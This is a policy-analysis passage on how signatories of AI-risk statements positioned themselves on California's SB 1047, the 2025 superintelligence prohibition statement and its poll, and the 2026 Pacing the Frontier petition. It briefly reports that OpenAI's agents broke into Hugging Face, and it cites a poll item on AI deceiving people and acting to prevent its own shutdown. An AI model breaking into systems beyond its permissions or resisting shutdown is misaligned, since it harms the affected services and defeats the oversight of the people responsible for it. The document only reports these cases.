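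GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, published a one-page summary with firmer proposals, also called *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. The limits that governments should "consider" become "a speed limit on capabilities growth", and the options to pause particular workloads become the option to shut experiments down. Pachocki and Clark are among the authors listed there too. A minister who reads only the summary will think they asked for a speed limit, when in the paper they asked governments to consider one.

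## What signatories supported when a law was proposed

Researchers can ask governments to "consider" a speed limit, but legislators have to vote on a specific text. In August 2024, California's legislators voted on Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced that February. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test whether those models could cause a catastrophe. In July, Fortune (2024) reported that even some companies and AI leaders who had previously called for regulation were pushing back against the bill.

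Several people who took sides on the proposed law had signed the joint statements of 2023. Before it was proposed, they had explained their preferred remedies mostly in interviews and blog posts, where each could describe a different one. Now they were all judging the same remedy, which included thresholds and penalties.

### What the bill required

The final text of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. In August 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that no known model had used that much computing power. Anyone who trained a covered model further counted as a developer under the bill only if they spent more than $10 million doing so.

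The drafters of the one-sentence statement had left out the mechanism. Wiener could not, because a developer has to know what to test for. His bill defined a "critical harm" as one of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
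- other harms of comparable severity.

The weapons clause is about misuse, and the clause on unsupervised models covers much of what people fear from loss of control. The bill did not cover lost jobs or propaganda, concerns that had persuaded some people to sign the pause letter. Its threshold for harm was also far below extinction. Wiener and two of the bill's backers told Lovely that they were much more focused on catastrophes short of extinction.

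Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. The developer would have to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous. It would also have to assess the model before release, and could not release one that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and could not punish employees who reported a dangerous model.

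The bill would not have required a licence or made developers automatically liable when someone misused their models. The Attorney General would have had to show that the company had broken one of its duties, many of which required it to take "reasonable care". Courts would have considered how good the company's protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

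Suppose a company had used $200 million worth of computing power to train a model and skipped the tests in its own protocol, and a gang had then used the model to bring down a power grid. The state could have sought damages plus a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost, or $20 million. The limit rose to 30% for a later violation. If the company had tested the model carefully and the gang had got round good safeguards, the company would have had a reasonable defence.

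### How Wiener softened it

Earlier versions of SB 1047 were tougher. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* goes through the changes point by point. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which was one of the bill's three sponsors and the political arm of the organisation behind the Statement on AI Risk.

The bill originally required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm, and Wiener replaced this with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. He limited civil penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. He also dropped the penalty of perjury for false certifications and the plan for a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and gave the office's main tasks to an existing agency. To protect open-source developers, who publish their models for others to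 modify, he added the $10 million threshold for further training.

By contrast, one amendment required companies to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, which they would otherwise have sent only to the state.

### Who took which side

A week before these amendments, Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who had co-written the *Science* paper, backed the bill in a letter with the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". To reassure politicians, the professors listed measures the bill did not include, such as licences, government permission and strict liability. Yet the *Science* paper, published that May, had said that governments must be prepared to license the most capable systems. The two positions are compatible,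 since people who call a bill a bare minimum presumably want more, but the three were evidently willing to accept much less than they had recommended.

They also praised the bill in different terms. Replying to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill, Bengio (2024) called it a "light touch and measured first step" in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. Hinton said it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth", according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. A politician could use these two quotations to support either a mild law or a strict one.

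Musk was more hesitant. In a post on 26 August, he called the decision "a tough call" but said California "should probably pass" the bill (Fortune, 2024). He said that for over 20 years he had wanted AI regulated like any other technology that might be a risk to the public.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter from OpenAI (2024), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of developing the most advanced models safely, but argued that the federal government should make the rules for them. He wrote that biological and nuclear risks were a matter of national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon objected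 to giving enforcement to state agencies but didn't call any of the required tests or safeguards unreasonable.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open-source models for fear of being held responsible for everything others did with them. The amendments didn't fully address this concern, because a developer still had to take reasonable care over modified copies of its model, and a company cannot take back a model it has published.

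Anthropic's position changed. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support the bill but would if Wiener accepted a list of changes. Its main objection was that the state could punish a company before any harm had occurred, although nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It preferred to let companies write their own protocols and hold them liable if a poor one contributed to a catastrophe.

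Wiener adopted some of the changes, including removing the Frontier Model Division, but kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, and the requirement that cloud providers check the identity of very large customers. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom in the company's second letter (Anthropic, 2024) that the bill was now halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it.

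The table separates companies from the people who lead them.

| Person or company | Text signed | Position on the bill | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Statement on AI Risk; *Science* paper | For | The risks are very real and need a law with teeth | Senator Scott Wiener's office |
| Yoshua Bengio | Pause letter; Statement on AI Risk; *Science* paper | For | A measured first step to protect the public | Bengio |
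| Stuart Russell | Pause letter; Statement on AI Risk; *Science* paper | For | Voluntary commitments are not enough | Bengio and colleagues |
| Elon Musk | Pause letter | For, with hesitation | Risk to the public | Fortune |
| Dan Hendrycks | Statement on AI Risk | For; his center's political arm sponsored the bill | More powerful models need workable safeguards | Senator Scott Wiener's office |
| Yann LeCun | 2015 research letter | Against | Start-ups and academics depend on open-source AI | Lovely |
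| Anthropic | None as a company; Amodei signed the Statement on AI Risk | Against the July version; cautiously favourable in August | Catastrophic misuse may be near, but rules must be flexible | Anthropic, July; Anthropic, August |
| OpenAI | None as a company; Sam Altman signed the Statement on AI Risk | Against | Frontier AI is a federal matter | OpenAI |
| Google | None as a company; Demis Hassabis signed the Statement on AI Risk | Against | Harm to AI development in California | The Markup |

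All the individuals in the table who had signed a text in 2023 favoured the bill. The opposition came from two companies whose leaders had also signed one. Kwon, not Altman, signed OpenAI's letter, and Google's position is poor evidence of what Hassabis thought. Amodei's own view is clearer because he signed Anthropic's second letter himself.

Some staff publicly disagreed with their employers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that in September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons, and said companies could feasibly test for such harms. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on controlling future systems, and the head of legal at Musk's xAI.

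### The veto

The Assembly had passed the bill by about three to one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) mainly objected to defining dangerous models by their size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

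Newsom was right that the bill would have left out cheap but dangerous models. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but it couldn't have lowered the $100 million minimum.

Newsom's reasons for the veto differed from the companies' objections. Opponents had said the bill would hurt start-ups, while Newsom objected that it left out smaller models. He also rejected Kwon's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He could have signed a general warning about catastrophic AI risk without contradicting his veto message.

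### Why people who shared a warning split over the bill

Disagreement about the risk explains some of the opposition. LeCun had long been sceptical of such fears. Zoe Lofgren, who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress, thought the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks", according to Lovely.

This explanation doesn't fit Anthropic well. The company had refused to back the July version, yet Amodei wrote that AI might make serious misuse possible in as little as one to three years, which is at least as alarming as anything in the four professors' letter. At OpenAI, Kwon treated weapons of mass destruction as serious enough for national security agencies, but he gave no date or probability, so little can be learned from his letter about how worried OpenAI's leaders were.

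Disagreement about the bill's design fits Anthropic's behaviour much better. In July it listed the changes it wanted, and it became cautiously favourable after Wiener made about half of them. Its view of the risk is unlikely to have changed much in those four weeks. But the amendments also made the bill cheaper to comply with, so a company that cared only about its costs might have changed its position in the same way.

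No amendment by the California legislature could have met OpenAI's objection. The way to test that objection is to see whether OpenAI would accept similar duties from Congress. Kwon's letter listed three federal bills that the company supported. As he described them, they would support the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and fund AI education, none of which would make OpenAI liable for anything.

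Lovely thought the explanation was money, writing that "AI's capitalists are defending their perceived material interests". He noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. KQED reported that OpenAI also hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. The bill's costs would have fallen on a handful of large developers, none of them run by Hinton, Bengio or Russell.

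But Anthropic would have had to pay to comply too, and so would Musk's xAI once its models were large enough, though cynics could still say that Musk wanted to burden OpenAI. The theory also has to explain why Altman asked for licences in 2023. One plausible explanation is that licences would have hindered newcomers, whereas SB 1047 exempted them and regulated only the biggest companies. An executive who thought only about market share would therefore have liked licences and disliked the bill, but so might one who sincerely believed that the federal government should regulate AI.

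Better evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. If the split was about risk, supporters and opponents should give different estimates of the danger when they answer anonymously. If it was about the bill's design, opponents should be able to name the changes they want and should back the bill once those changes are made. Commercial interest would be the better explanation if companies' positions followed their own estimates of what compliance would cost, or if staff who know the same models but don't have to speak for the company disagreed with it.

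The employees' statement is some evidence of that last kind. A researcher at one top AI company also told Lovely that their safety colleagues seemed broadly supportive of the bill and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". But the employees who signed were a self-selected group from companies with thousands of staff, and safety researchers may worry more about the risk than their colleagues do. On the public record, disagreement over the bill's design explains Anthropic's behaviour fairly well, and commercial interest probably explains some of OpenAI's and Google's, though it is impossible to tell how much from letters written to persuade.

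### Anthropic and the professors after the veto

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a transparency bill that would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It left out the broad duty of care that had made SB 1047 contentious. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September. The company still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, as OpenAI had in 2024, but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Newsom signed the bill three weeks later. SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, which again supports the design explanation, although the law would also cost developers less to comply with than SB 1047.

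Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig backed a different kind of Californian proposal, SB 813. The 2025 version would have had the state authorise private organisations to certify AI developers or their models. Certification would have been voluntary, and would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over harm. In an open letter, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called the proposal "the most responsive, well-designed model yet". Gillian Hadfield, another co-author of the *Science* paper, also signed.

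The professors had backed SB 1047 partly because it would hold companies accountable for harm, but they now backed a bill that offered companies some protection from liability. These positions are compatible if the certifiers are strict enough that certified models are safer. A weak certifier would be a serious problem, because victims could find it harder to sue even though the model was no safer. The idea also had some appeal for industry. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei had listed private regulators among the ways to give companies an incentive to prevent catastrophes. The signatories' support for two such different bills suggests that they cared more about getting a binding law than about any one design.

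### Altman and OpenAI, from licences to the White House accord

Altman changed his message more visibly than the professors did. Two years after asking the Senate to require licences, he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior government approval would be, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

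A licence is a form of prior approval, so this looks like a reversal. Cruz's question was loaded, though, and licensing a company is different from approving each of its products. Still, Altman was no longer asking for licences. He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework, which is much closer to Kwon's letter than to his own 2023 testimony. He may have changed his mind about the remedy or adapted his message to a Republican Senate, and he could have said all this while still believing in the risk.

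On 9 September 2026, two months after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). The call fits Kwon's argument two years earlier for leaving frontier AI to the federal government, and it went further than the federal bills he had listed then. It doesn't yet show whether OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 on principle, because companies can favour a national law to get rid of stricter state ones. OpenAI's support for a federal bill with duties and penalties at least as strong as those in Wiener's bill would be better evidence.

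Twenty days later, and exactly two years after Newsom's veto, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei, who had published an essay that month in favour of pacing AI development, had joined the same accord as companies that disagreed with him about pacing.

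SB 1047, which Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed, would also have required outside audits. Companies would have had to publish a redacted copy of each audit report, and the Attorney General could have sued them. The accord is voluntary, and though Trump called it "morally binding", no one can enforce it in court.

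## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

Thirteen months after Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill, SB 1047, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence demand that went much further. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would have to last at least until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in".

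The sentence has 30 words, eight more than the Statement on AI Risk, and it proposes a remedy, which the 2023 drafters had avoided. Its signatories include people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign.

### Why the institute named a remedy

Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, wanted the new text to separate people whom the 2023 Statement on AI Risk had brought together. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), he described two camps among people who worry about AI safety. One thinks somebody is bound to build superintelligence, so it had better be their own company or country. The other thinks nobody should race to build it. People from both camps had signed the 2023 statement. Tegmark thought most people, including senior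 decision-makers, did not know about this split, and one of his main aims in 2025 was to make them aware of it.

By naming a remedy, Tegmark accepted that he would lose one of the camps.

Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, guessed that the drafters had added the conditions for lifting the prohibition as a compromise to appeal to sceptics. Nate Soares would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences. Mowshowitz, who also signed, felt the same.

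The preamble also accommodates a range of views. It starts with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, then lists concerns about superintelligence, from people losing their economic role, freedom and dignity to national security risks and "even potential human extinction". Extinction was the subject of the 2023 sentence, but here it is the last item in the preamble's list and does not appear in the sentence calling for a prohibition. Bruce Schneier could therefore have signed this statement without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

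The institute also describes the signatories there as people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence". This position is weaker than the sentence below it. Someone who wants companies to slow down opposes a rush, but may not want a government to forbid the work.

### Who signed and who did not

The first signatories included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, according to the Future of Life Institute. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* pointed out that another of them, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, was an early supporter of President Trump, whose own officials were dismissing talk of existential risk at the time. (Transformer's publisher receives money from the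 institute.)

The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and almost 65,000 by the end of October, according to the newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By then the signatories included Andrew Yao, Emad Mostaque, seven former members of Congress and some researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A copy of the statement's page shows 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, reports more than 110,000.

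Hinton signed the statement, although in 2023 he had called a pause unrealistic and wanted development to continue. These positions can be compatible, because a company could obey a prohibition on superintelligence and still sell and improve its present models, at least until they came close to superintelligence. But his earlier objection to a pause, that China would not stop if the United States did, also applies to a prohibition.

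Tegmark wrote that he personally offered the text to the chief executives of all the US frontier AI companies, and that none signed. Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The group presumably also included Musk, the most famous signatory of the pause letter.

Not everyone who declined to sign wants a race. An employee of one leading company told Tegmark that he would sign if he weren't afraid for his career. Tegmark responded by inviting nervous employees to email him a promise to sign if five or ten colleagues also did. This would solve the problem of ten worried researchers in a laboratory each waiting for the others to sign.

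Several people who commented on Tegmark's post gave other reasons. One, apparently an OpenAI employee, thought the statement was too vague to turn into good law and feared that a prohibition would push development into secrecy. This person still encouraged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign it, and said that, as far as they knew, nobody at OpenAI had suffered for supporting SB 1047. Another, who had signed the 2023 sentence, would happily have signed a statement that demanded only scientific consensus, but did not trust the public to decide. A third wanted both global coordination and safety work in case coordination failed, and thought that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. The statement does not call for any company to stop alone, so this person was rejecting Tegmark's description of the camps more than the statement itself.

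### What the sentence leaves open

The institute published two definitions of superintelligence. The preamble defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the launch release requires it to outperform all humans at only "most" such tasks. A system might well meet only the second definition if it beat every mathematician, programmer and lawyer but was poor at persuading people and forgot what it had done the week before.

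"Development" is just as hard to define. No company has a separate project solely for making superintelligence, so somebody has to decide when ordinary AI research becomes prohibited. Mowshowitz took the sentence to mean, roughly, that nobody may do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. One signatory commented on Mowshowitz's post that the prohibition should also cover human-level AI, because more hardware would quickly make it superhuman. Another commenter wanted that too but doubted that enough people would agree to it yet.

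The drafters didn't specify who should impose the prohibition, which could be a treaty, a set of national laws or a promise by the companies. One commenter on Tegmark's post argued that it need not involve law, citing the biologists' moratorium of 1975 and the guidelines that space agencies follow to avoid contaminating other planets. That reading is legitimate, though "prohibition" is an odd word for a voluntary guideline.

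The first condition requires broad scientific consensus but doesn't specify which scientists must agree or how large a majority is needed. They must agree that superintelligence "will" be developed safely, which is a stricter requirement than agreeing that it can be. Researchers might agree that a careful team could develop it safely and still doubt that the leading company would be careful.

Commenters under Tegmark's post argued about the second condition, public buy-in. The 2023 signatory who distrusted it feared a decision by referendum, mentioned Brexit, and listed useful things that people had once opposed, including the smallpox vaccine and seat belts. Someone replied that public buy-in does not require a vote, only that humanity has some collective say. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected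 that the prohibition would in practice be more or less permanent.

The prohibition could be permanent, because the drafters wrote "not lifted before", which sets a minimum, like "at least 6 months" in the pause letter. A government that kept the prohibition after both conditions were met would not be contradicting the statement. People who want superintelligence never to exist can therefore sign alongside people who want a ten-year pause and people who want a safety test. Some of Tegmark's commenters thought the difference didn't matter yet, since all three groups would recommend the same thing today.

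### What signatories said they meant

Russell gave the best-known explanation of the statement in the institute's launch release. He wrote that "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could well cause human extinction. In the same release, Tegmark said that experts want to "ban" superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and the institute's own newsletter also used the word "ban".

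Russell's explanation also leaves out the public support that the sentence he signed requires. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe but most people still did not want it, his safety requirement would let the company go ahead, while the statement would still prohibit it.

The table compares his interpretation of the statement with others. Beyer's comes from Mowshowitz. For Mullen and Bannon, the table gives Tegmark's account of why they signed, from Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 podcast debate. The rest come from the launch release.

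| Signatory | Main worry | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist | Extinction | Adequate safety measures |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | Misaligned systems and malicious use | Research into AI that cannot harm people; a stronger say for the public |
| Yuval Noah Harari, historian | The breakdown of civilisation's "operating system" | Controllable tools instead |
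| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | Autonomous machines that nobody can control | Rapid work on useful tools, but no superintelligence |
| Walter Kim, evangelical leader | A race without moral guidance | Clear moral limits |
| Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland | Damage to "our common humanity" | Human-centred AI that serves dignity and justice |
| Don Beyer, US congressman | Unspecified danger | Developers and policymakers "must consider" it |
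| Steve Bannon, political strategist | Workers who depend on handouts | None given |
| Mike Mullen, retired admiral | Loss of control as a threat to national security | None given |
| Jon Wolfsthal, former National Security Council official | AI that escapes human control | No release until developers and funders know it cannot escape |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt, actor | AI that grooms children and hooks people on junk | Specific tools for medicine and security |

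The religious and military signatories sound surprisingly alike. Moore and Kim both wrote about machines that people cannot control, which also worried Mullen and Wolfsthal. Tegmark, however, said in the debate that faith leaders had signed out of concern for human dignity and because they saw no reason to help atheists build a new god. The politicians differ more. Bannon reportedly fears economic harm, since even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could take people's jobs. Beyer's explanation is mild and could apply to almost any technology.

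The signatories also disagree about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he apparently expects that people may one day do so. Moore called creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. The actor Stephen Fry said that it would by definition be a power we could neither understand nor control. If he is right, there can never be a scientific consensus that it is safe, and the ban he signed would be permanent, whether or not he thought of it that way.

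Gordon-Levitt may have had a different kind of AI in mind. He complained about AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertisements, and said this is what big technology companies mean by "superintelligence". Companies can do all of that with models far less capable than either of the institute's definitions requires, so the prohibition would not stop them.

### Dean Ball's objection

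Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and would sign Pacing the Frontier the following July, attacked the statement as soon as it appeared. He said that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that such coordination would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

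In the debate with Tegmark, Ball argued that a prohibition would need a law that defines superintelligence. He imagined a future model, GPT-7, that solves old mathematical problems, beats any human at coding and legal reasoning, and speeds up AI research, all without endangering anyone. He expected such a system by about 2030 and feared that lawmakers would define superintelligence broadly enough to ban it.

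Researchers must also build at least large parts of a system to find out whether it is safe. A prohibition that lasts until they know it is safe would therefore either block the research needed to lift it or exempt somebody. The exempt group, perhaps a cartel of governments, would have a monopoly, which Ball also considered dangerous.

Ball said that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the condition about safety, which Kokotajlo thought the drafters had added to please people like Ball. His position makes some sense, because nobody needs to do research under a permanent ban, so there would be no exempt group to worry about. He may also have assumed that nobody would try to enforce such a ban. Mowshowitz didn't believe he would have stayed silent.

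Defenders replied that people can agree on a goal before they agree on a method. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a vague statement first creates common knowledge that people care, and specific plans can follow. He also asked why Ball's version of the prohibition, bad as it sounded, would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark pointed out that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is much easier to restrict.

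Tegmark said in the debate that "the vagueness was not a bug, but a feature", because he wanted to create the political will first and let experts draft the law afterwards. When Shapira pressed him on how the law would work, he said it need not define superintelligence at all. Companies would have to persuade independent experts that a powerful system was safe enough, much as drug companies have to persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ball replied that this was a licensing regime instead of a ban, and Tegmark did not disagree.

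Safety standards deal fairly well with the problem of definition, but not with the problem of research. A drug company develops its drug before testing it, so the FDA is a model for controlling release, whereas the signatories asked for a prohibition on development. Tegmark's other example, nuclear power, fits better. He said that a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor. But engineers understand reactors well enough to do that calculation, and nobody can yet do it for a superintelligence. The public has no vote on new drugs, so the FDA comparison again leaves out the second condition.

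Tegmark argued that enforcing a prohibition abroad would not require a world government. He said the Chinese leadership likes control and would not let a company build something that could overthrow it, and that American security officials would come to see the same danger. As evidence, he cited Musk's account of warning Chinese officials about this in 2023 and seeing "a lot of long faces", a month before China issued AI rules. The anecdote is second-hand, and China had plenty of other reasons to regulate chatbots.

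Mowshowitz argued more convincingly that a sensible prohibition would hardly affect anyone for several years if critics such as Krishnan are right not to expect superintelligence soon. This holds only if regulators can tell which projects are getting close to it, and Ball argued that they can't. Ball is right that nobody can weigh the harms and benefits of a prohibition without knowing who would enforce it and against what. Leaving this unspecified is a less serious defect in a declaration than in a policy, but the signatories did use the word "prohibition", and many of them would probably reject each other's version of it.

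Kokotajlo conceded from the start that the sentence was not a detailed proposal. In July 2026 his organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a detailed proposal that called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Officials can check whether a date has passed much more easily than whether a consensus exists, but Moore considers superintelligence immoral and could hardly support a plan to build it in 2040.

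### The institute's poll

The institute released a poll with the statement to show that the public supported its position. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the poll, conducted online with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. The pollsters recruited respondents by text message and from a panel, weighted the sample to match the population, and gave a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

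Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The examples included scientific discovery, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. The pollsters told respondents that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that many researchers thought it could arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. The pollsters also said that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

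When asked how such AI should be developed, 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16% fell in between.

The institute added the first two groups together and reported 64%. Its launch release described them all as wanting scientific agreement on safety first, but omitted that nearly half of them had chosen never. Mowshowitz went further and wrote that the polling showed 64% agreement with the statement, but the answer options did not mention a prohibition or public buy-in. A respondent who chose "only after" could have been thinking of a worldwide treaty, or of the kind of testing a new car goes through.

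Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" overstates the survey result. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). He apparently counted everyone else as an opponent, including people who weren't sure and the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes.

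Other answers suggest that many respondents had no settled policy in mind. In a separate question about advanced AI in general, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe. Regulating AI like software, which is roughly what Ball wants, had more support than the pause, so at least a quarter of respondents must have supported both policies.

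Bryson Gillette also reported that people who knew more about AI were warier of it. Among those who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 72% were in the "never" or "only after" groups, compared with 49% of those who scored low. However, people got points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who had read a lot of alarming news about AI would have done well on this test, so the score partly measures worry.

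AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, offering a ban and safety rules as separate choices and presenting most policies with the strongest objection to each. Voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. This does not refute the 64% in the 2025 poll, because the samples and questions differ and eight months of news had passed. But it suggests that many of that 64% wanted something closer to Russell's safety measures than to the ban in Tegmark's press release.

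## Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Nine months later, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published a different request. They asked the US government to help develop ways of controlling the speed of AI development in case the world ever needs them, but did not ask for a prohibition or a pause.

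A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Signatories could add a personal comment, and 70 had done so by the end of the first day, so readers can learn more about what these signatories meant than they can for any earlier text.

### What the signatories assert and request

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) consists of two short paragraphs and a one-sentence request. The signatories write that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They see "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They add that the world lacks the tools to set a pace for the most advanced AI as a whole.

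The signatories say firmly that a risk exists, but they don't give a probability or say how bad the result could be. They describe how the risk could develop only up to the point where people can no longer control the systems, and they don't use the word "extinction". They want the government to support an effort to develop tools that somebody might later use to slow AI development. The government could do everything they ask without AI development slowing.

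Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do, even though all would prefer to slow down together. A promise to slow down doesn't help much, because no company can see what the others are doing in their data centres.

The technical tools would therefore have to include ways to check what companies are doing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz lists as a starting point the result that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the company reports enough about how it ran them. In principle, an inspector could rerun a small sample of the work a company claims its chips were doing, and a mismatch would expose a false report. The governance tools would have to include rules for who inspects, who decides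 when to slow down, and what happens to a company that refuses, all of which the signatories leave open.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought the situation was so dangerous that a lab should stop even if the others carried on, and that its example would make it easier for them to stop too. He added that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. A company that expects to lose market share has a reason to wait for its rivals, unless it also expects to cause a catastrophe by continuing.

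The request is also ambiguous about what should be paced. It concerns "the frontier of automated AI development", which, read strictly, means AI that builds AI and excludes a larger model that people train in the ordinary way. But just before the request, the signatories write of pacing "frontier-wide progress", which would include such a model. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI noticed the problem but still signed, writing that he did not know whether automated research was "the right or only thing" to pace.

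### Who was behind the text

Accounts of who wrote the statement are incomplete. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Before publication, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic circulated the statement and shared it with colleagues at Google DeepMind, according to Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question*, which cites Bloomberg. The day after publication, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios.

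Altman's remark shows that at least one employer, OpenAI, influenced the petition's wording, which makes the petition look less like employees defying their managers by appealing to a government about their own industry. He didn't say which words OpenAI had influenced. Nate Soares guessed that "everyone's communications teams" had fought over the text.

The organisers also had some say over the list of names. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he signed with his real name, but that the organisers decided it would be cooler to list him as Roon.

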